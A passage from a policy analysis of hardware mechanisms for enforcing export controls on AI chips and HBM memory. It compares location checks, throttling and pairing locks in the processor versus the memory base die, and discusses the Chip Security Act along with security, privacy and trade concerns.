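NVHBM would avoid the standards problem because Nvidia designs both ends of the connection. It may also have much of the effect of a lock, though it doesn't contain one, because another company's processor cannot use an NVHBM stack unless the processor's designer copies Nvidia's private link. Loose NVHBM stacks would therefore be much less useful to Huawei than standard HBM4E.

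For most other functions, the processor is the better place.

| Function | In the processor | In the base die |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming location | possible now on some models | no network connection of its own |
| Counting calculations | counters already exist, but need protection | can count only memory traffic |
| Stopping diverted memory from working elsewhere | not possible | possible with a lock |
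| Slowing a model down | several cheap methods | mainly slows the writing of answers |

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) provides some evidence on the last row. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100, a processor from 2020, running language models. Cutting its memory speed to an eighth reduced performance in writing answers by 68%. But restricting the cache, the small fast memory inside the processor, reduced performance by up to 80% and could slow either the reading of prompts or the writing of answers. The circuits they propose for this need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells. A base die that contains the memory controller could slow the memory in the same way, but a government with access to the processor's design would have little reason to prefer that method.

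The base die's main advantage is that the same few companies supply memory to all accelerator designers. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and many smaller companies would each have to add a processor-based function separately, while three memory makers could put the same key in nearly all HBM made outside China. Because the key would come from a different company than the processor, a dishonest processor designer could not remove it.

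Any such function is years away. SK hynix and Samsung already have working HBM4E base dies, so the first realistic opportunity to add one would be HBM5 or a later custom version. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide use. On that estimate, a project that began now would reach wide use between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Accelerators sold before then would keep working without the function, a problem that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also raises about FlexHEG.

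### Security, privacy and the incentive to build substitutes

According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill requires neither. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by a group that campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that bars interpreting it as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip.

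That answer works for location checks and would also work for an identity key, but not for a pairing lock, which is meant to stop memory from working. Under that clause, the Commerce Department could not use the Chip Security Act to require a pairing lock, so Congress would have to pass another law. A lock would also create security risks. Someone who stole the keys that authorise pairing could unlock diverted memory, and an attacker who used a flaw to lock working stacks could disable a data centre. Designers could reduce the second risk by making the pairing permanent, with no command to reverse it. But permanent pairing could not be revoked if the processor was later smuggled, so the lock would stop the diversion of loose memory but not of complete accelerators.

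Privacy is a harder problem for the base die than for a location check, because the model's weights and its record of each conversation constantly pass through the base die. An identity circuit does not need access to this data, but a customer cannot confirm that it has none by examining a finished stack. FlexHEG's designers recommend open designs for the security processor, and memory makers could likewise publish the design of the identity circuit. Outside laboratories could then cut open sample dies and compare them with the published design. This would reassure most customers, though it would not prove that every die matched the design.

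Foreign customers may still distrust the arrangement. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. South Korea has reason to hesitate too, because if Washington controlled the pairing keys, it could stop SK hynix's memory from working in a new customer's processor even after SK hynix had sold it. Shared control of the keys might make the arrangement acceptable, but it would let each government delay the others' business.

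Supporters of location checks argue that they would reduce demand for Chinese alternatives. The CAIS Action Fund says that if officials can confirm where chips are, they can approve more exports, and countries will buy American chips instead of inferior Chinese ones. Beijing has called the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

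The export ban on HBM already gives Chinese companies a strong incentive to build substitutes. A lock in Korean memory would make smuggled stacks less useful and so increase those companies' need for domestic ones, but it would add little to the effect of the ban. Buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia, who can now buy American accelerators, might react more strongly. They have few alternatives as long as Chinese makers cannot supply even their own market, but they would have more by the early 2030s, when locked memory could first be common.
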